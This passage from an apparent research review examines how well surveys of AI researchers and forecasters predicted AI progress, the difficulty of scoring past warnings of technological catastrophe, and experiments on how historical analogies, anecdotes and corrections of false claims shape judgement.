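Grace repeated her 2016 survey of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which went to people who had published at six leading venues. Of those contacted, 2,778, or 15 per cent, answered. Each task drew around 250 estimates. Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The table compares the year when each task's average curve reached 50 per cent with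 what happened.

| Task | Survey | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | Early 2020s | Robots could not do it by 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Before late 2026 |
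| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not by late 2026 |

The largest error is in mathematics. The survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples of long-standing problems, and AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The task also required the machine to work without further human input, and Anthropic had reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that one of its models found the core of a refutation of another famous conjecture that way. The respondents' date was therefore about 24 years too late. They also expected AI to need until 2045 to prove theorems fit for top journals. It can now prove such theorems, though the survey's task also included choosing which ones to prove.

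The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have predicted dates that were too early for many everyday skills and too late for essays. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them.

Comparing the 2023 dates with events so far introduces a selection effect. A forecast of 2050 can be proved too late as soon as the milestone is reached, but it can't be proved too early until 2050. So as of 2026, most of the 2023 forecasts could only have been proved too late. If no robot can wire a house by 2040, the forecast for that task will probably look too optimistic. The 2016 survey is a fairer test of bias because more of its dates have passed.

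The surveys' best-known result is the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues report asking some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, shortly before large language models took off. The respondents' date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The date also depends heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, respondents asked to name years put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

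Shorter-range forecasts have done better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The first five rows of the table are tests of AI systems.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
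| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

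Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their worry doesn't seem to have made them exaggerate the pace of progress. The median forecast was too high for only one of the five tests, and it underestimated revenue by nearly half. The worried forecasters did overestimate how worried everyone else would be.

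Expert panels have also been too cautious. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The test's questions change, so later scores could be lower, but on this evidence the experts' forecast was about five years too late.

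### Warnings of harm

No comparable record exists for warnings of harm. In *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer reports asking several people in AI safety for a list of past predictions of technological doom and finding none. The writer suggested spending up to $20,000 to create one, which would record whether each warning came from the people building the technology and whether it would have survived scrutiny at the time.

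One reply to the post offered a much closer comparison than coffee. Around 2005, campaigners warned that machines built molecule by molecule could start an arms race or replicate out of control as "grey goo", and they expected the technology within about ten years. It never arrived, because the engineering was far too hard. Some of them, including Yudkowsky, now warn about AI. Their failed prediction is a fair reason to doubt their dates for AI, but it does not show that the earlier technology would have been safe, and AI has mostly been arriving earlier than researchers expected.

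*The Doomers Were Right*, a 2025 essay by algon33, takes the opposite side. In its examples, people who warned about new things were often correct about what would change. Coffee houses did help rebels to organise, though they did not destroy society. Writing and printing did weaken the habit of reciting from memory. algon33 concedes that the warnings exaggerated the damage and often missed the benefits.

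Critics replied that algon33 was picking cases too. They listed their own, including the Rapture (the sudden taking up of believers to heaven), which people have predicted for many different dates. They said that only an unbiased collection could show whether people overestimate new threats. Critics also objected that warnings about moral decline and warnings about extinction are different kinds of claims. Both objections are right, and they apply just as well to lists of panics. Defenders answered that the essay was only meant to counter the impression that alarmists are always wrong, which it does.

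The most careful sceptical case is Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay on failed apocalypses. He traces popular fear of technological doom to the years after the First World War, and finds that people worry about each predicted apocalypse for about twenty or thirty years and then gradually lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the argument. In his view, the inference from "possible" to "soon" fails each time.

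This is a better sample than a single story because Landau-Taylor includes the fears that became popular and some that didn't. But the predictions are difficult to score. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo, as Landau-Taylor acknowledges, but civilisation survived. Baldwin was right that bombers were dangerous but overestimated the scale of the destruction, so marking his prediction "true" or "false" would ignore part of what happened. Warnings about nuclear war are even harder to score because they describe what would happen in such a war, and there hasn't been one since 1945.

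Some predictions may fail because people act on them. Landau-Taylor counts the fear of pollution among the failed apocalypses, but he also writes that rich countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The warnings may be part of the reason the apocalypse didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten readers replying to Alexander had the same argument about Y2K, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000. Programmers fixed a great deal of software beforehand. But one reader estimated that about half of small businesses had done nothing, so he had expected real damage, and very little occurred. The repairs probably don't explain everything, then, and some of the fear was excessive. A good count would have to record what people did after each warning.

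Landau-Taylor also dismisses Grace's surveys because he thinks guesses about superhuman AI can't establish when it will come. The researchers' prediction about mathematics was off by 24 years, which supports him, though AI succeeded sooner than they expected.

The surveys do contain warnings of harm that someone may be able to score one day. In 2023 the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI able to do every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at only 0.38 per cent. Those records come from questions that close within a year or two, so nobody knows how well their skill carries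 over to this one.

The survey of 421 forecasters comes closest to a scored warning. The forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for its models' help with biological and similar weapons during 2025, a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity and a 65 per cent chance for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. By the usual measure, average squared error, answering "50 per cent" every time would have done very slightly better. Three questions prove little, and a higher rating is not a harm. Still, many of the forecasters were worried about AI, and if anything the group underestimated the chance that the weapons rating would rise.

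### The warning that nobody could record

Predictions that the world will end have always failed, as people sometimes point out, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Suppose ten past technologies had each carried a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, but anyone around to look back would see ten survivals out of ten, just as they would if all ten had been harmless. On this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the perfect record is not evidence about how dangerous the technologies were.

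Philosophers disagree about whether that goes too far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and hears them all fire and miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. If he can draw a conclusion from being alive, perhaps people can treat humanity's survival as some evidence that its technologies were not very dangerous.

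Even on Leslie's view, the evidence is thin. Few technologies before AI could plausibly have killed everyone, and nuclear weapons, the best-known candidate, are only 81 years old. If they had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving until now. The record up to 2026 is therefore quite compatible with an annual risk that most people would call intolerable.

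This problem affects only warnings of total extinction. Smaller disasters and near misses leave survivors and documents, so anyone who builds the missing dataset could start there and check how often the people closest to a technology predicted these events.

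## Experiments on how historical stories and corrections change judgement

A complete count of past warnings would change the argument about AI only if people gave it more weight than a good story. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how much a historical comparison sways people, and how far their views move back when they learn that a claim was false. Almost none of this work is about AI, so applying it to AI mostly means inferring from studies of foreign policy, medicine and invented news reports.

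### Irrelevant hints of an earlier war

*Seeing the past in the present* (1981) reports three experiments by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. In the best known, 42 political science undergraduates read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich included details that had no bearing on the decision. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, which hinted at the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the Churchill version recommended a more forceful response.

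The other two experiments tested experts. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players and, despite their expertise, gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

Gilovich's samples were very small, and later work has found weaker effects. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments on current events. In two of them, people read that either the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 or the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938 had helped cause the Second World War. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States took a hard or a conciliatory line on Iran's nuclear programme, and estimated how likely Iran was to seek weapons. If the lessons worked, readers of the Munich text would be more pessimistic about conciliation,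 and readers of the Versailles text would be more pessimistic about a hard line.

In the third experiment, everyone read about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998, and only the lesson differed. Some versions of the article claimed that new evidence showed the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others that they had prevented something worse. Participants then predicted whether Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State would succeed. The fourth experiment varied how much a referendum in Kosovo was said to have contributed to the war there, and asked about Catalonia.

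The table gives each experiment's effect size as a correlation, where 0 means the lesson made no difference and a positive number means people's expectations moved toward what the lesson implied. The last column gives the effect for people who knew much less than average about the current event.

| Current event | People | Everyone | Less informed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, Belgian students | 132 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
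| Iran, British adults | 392 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Italy and Islamic State | 361 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Catalonia | 397 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| All four combined | 1,282 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The combined effect across all participants is too small to distinguish from zero. Among less informed people it is still modest. If one such person were picked at random from each side of the experiment, the person whose lesson implied a bad outcome would be the more pessimistic one about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the lesson had no effect. The result for Italy also needs care, because the paper's table of group averages and its text report effects in opposite directions. Two columns in the table may be swapped.

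These numbers make Gilovich's result look too large. Even with his 42 students split into only two groups, he would have needed an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Ghilani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.08. Gilovich asked for recommendations and the later team asked for predictions, so both results could be right, but small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

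### Comparisons that speakers make openly

Writers on AI usually name their historical case instead of hinting at it. The closest test of this practice is *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), which surveyed 4,444 Americans in three experiments. Respondents read about a president choosing a policy in an invented crisis set in 2030. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president responds with force. Some respondents also read the president's reason, that appeasing Hitler at Munich had led only to further conquests.

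On average, a historical comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share with a good opinion of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. If the same is true of arguments about AI, opening with Rutherford or Fermi may improve readers' opinion of the writer more than it increases their support for the argument.

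The 7.4-point difference is between a president who gave a historical reason and one who gave none. People found the policy about equally convincing when the president instead cited government experts' recommendation. A historical reason was more convincing than an appeal to the president's "gut". Blair and colleagues also expected stories of past failures to persuade better than stories of past successes, but found no sign of it.

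Two of their comparisons had no detectable effect. In these, the president cited the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to explain a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Those wars are reasons not to overthrow a government, but they don't show that a limited strike would work. The researchers suggest that a comparison has to support the chosen policy directly to have an effect. If so, audiences notice some mismatches between a story and its conclusion, which is encouraging for anyone who objects to lists like Miron's. But the researchers did not test that explanation separately, and they describe the earlier evidence on analogies and public opinion as mostly weak or null.

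### Officials with a war to decide

Unlike survey respondents, the American officials studied in Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) had something at stake. In 1965 they decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. Khong argues that they used historical analogies to think, for example to work out what was at stake and which options would succeed, and not only to justify policies they had already chosen.

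Part of the evidence is that officials made the comparisons in private meetings and memoranda as well as in speeches. Khong also shows that an analogy can explain why officials chose one option over another. Their favourite analogy was the Korean War, in which the United States had saved the South but drawn in China by advancing too far north. Someone reasoning from Korea would intervene in Vietnam but increase the pressure gradually to avoid provoking China again, which is roughly what President Lyndon Johnson did.

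George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred the comparison with the French, whom Vietnamese forces had defeated at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In an October 1964 memorandum, he also listed differences between South Vietnam and South Korea, such as South Korea's stable government and the open invasion it had faced. His colleagues knew these differences but kept using the Korean analogy.

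This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the decisions were real, but there is no control group. Officials who already wanted to fight in Vietnam had a reason to find the Korean analogy convincing, and we can't observe what they would have decided in 1965 without it. Khong's argument about why they chose one option over others partly addresses this problem, because a wish to fight would not by itself explain the gradual approach. Fear of China could explain it without any analogy, though for these officials that fear came largely from Korea.

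Johnson's advisers had the facts about Korea right, so fact-checking would not have helped them. They needed to ask whether Vietnam resembled Korea in the ways that mattered.

### Anecdotes against statistics

Experiments have long suggested that a vivid case can influence people more than statistics from many cases. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes a study by Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett in which undergraduates choosing courses followed the recommendations of a handful of students and largely ignored average ratings from hundreds.

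But reviews of the research disagreed about whether stories or statistics are more persuasive. According to *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, earlier reviews judged stories more persuasive, while a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that statistics were. Another meta-analysis, led by Simon Zebregs in 2015, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions.

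Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* to find out when anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged because the threat was severe, the subject was health, or the issue affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the subject wasn't health, or the issue affected other people.

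Extinction is as severe as threats get, so the finding suggests that stories should work better than statistics in arguments about AI risk. That may hold only for people who already take the danger seriously. Someone who finds extinction by AI far-fetched may not feel threatened, and a count of past warnings might be more persuasive to that person than to a worried one. Nobody has tested whether the effect depends on how seriously people take the danger.

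*Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports experiments in which people read a statistical summary of how well vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches, sometimes along with one patient's good or bad experience. The anecdotes added no information beyond the summary, but they still affected people's decisions. So a writer who tells the story of Szilard and then adds that experts are often right may still leave readers with an exaggerated impression of how often experts are wrong.

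### When people know that the story is false

The *continued influence effect* is people's tendency to keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it is false. In the standard experiment, participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early message implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one withdraws that claim. When participants are then asked open questions, such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the flammable materials. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found in 1994 that people do this even when they can recall the correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that warning people about the effect in advance doesn't remove it.

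Researchers measure the effect by comparing people who read the claim and its correction with people who never read the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual result, which is that a correction reduces reliance on the claim but often leaves it higher than among people who never saw the claim.

Estimates of how much influence a false claim keeps after it is corrected vary widely. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a large remaining effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Chan's team drew on just eight research reports, so its figure may reflect the methods of a few laboratories.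 In both analyses, corrections reduced the false claim's influence but usually did not eliminate it.

The most reliable way to improve a correction is to replace the false claim with another explanation. If the messages say only that the flammable materials weren't there, readers have no cause for the fire and tend to fall back on the old one. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the false claim less when the correction supplied a different cause, such as arson. A good correction of the Watson story would therefore mention his son's remark about five expected orders, which may be where the number came from.

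Other features of a correction matter less than people often think. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021), Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues found that the order of the myth and the fact made little difference. Ullrich Ecker, Lucy Butler and Anne Hamby (2020) found no consistent advantage to presenting a correction as a story. A dull correction can therefore work about as well as an entertaining one, provided people read it.

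Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from whoever made the false claim, and worse when the claim had a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. The manure forecast has all three disadvantages, because the story is attributed to The Times, it circulated widely, and no one prominently challenged it for more than ten years. Davies's retraction should have helped, but few readers of the story will see the Wikipedia discussion page that contains it.

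Frightening claims may be harder to undo than comforting ones. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections cancelled the effect of positive misinformation but only part of the effect of negative misinformation. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative claims had moved attitudes further. By analogy, Buck's three-in-a-million chance of burning the atmosphere might keep more of its influence after correction than a cheerful story about horses. The physicists' report on ignition is the kind of correction most likely to help, because it replaces the number with a calculation.

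The continued influence effect is an error only when the conclusion depended on the false claim. Davies did not make this error when he stood by his general argument about markets, because it had other support.

### Comparisons with AI

Research on AI analogies deals mostly with what people compare AI to, and much less with how the comparisons affect people. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect a new technology, from how people develop it to how courts and legislators respond. He also lists 55 analogies for AI. According to Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview* (2025), he sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise.

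Maas argues that word choice can steer policy. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples, such as calling AI a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology". A government that thinks of AI as a strategic asset would probably guard it from rivals, while one that thinks of it as an enabling technology, like electricity, would want it to spread. His account is plausible and draws on legal and historical cases, but it has the same weakness as Khong's evidence, since officials may choose the metaphor that suits a policy they already favour. A Rockefeller Foundation article draws the parallel with Vietnam directly, pointing out that AI is more complex than any one metaphor suggests, just as Vietnam differed from Munich and Korea.

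For *From tools to thieves* (2025), researchers asked Americans for metaphors for AI, because people often struggle to put their views of such a complicated technology into words. As the title suggests, the answers ranged from something useful to something criminal. They show what people think AI is like, but a person who calls it a thief may have chosen the word because they already disliked AI.

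In three experiments with 10,800 participants, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, headlines about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it, while political ideology made no clear difference. This correlation doesn't show that raising someone's concern would change their vote.

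Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons, electricity or earlier panics changes people's concern about AI or their support for regulating it. The nearest evidence comes from foreign policy. It suggests that a named comparison would persuade people slightly more than giving no reason, but no more than an expert's opinion, and would work best on people who know little about AI.

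An experiment on AI could copy Blair and colleagues' design. All respondents would read about the same politician proposing the same limit on AI companies. One group would get no reason for the limit, a second would get the story of Rutherford and Szilard as Russell tells it, a third would get that story with the five-year wait for fission restored, and a fourth would get a plain statement that experts are worried. If the effect were as small as Ghilani's average, each group would need about 2,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.
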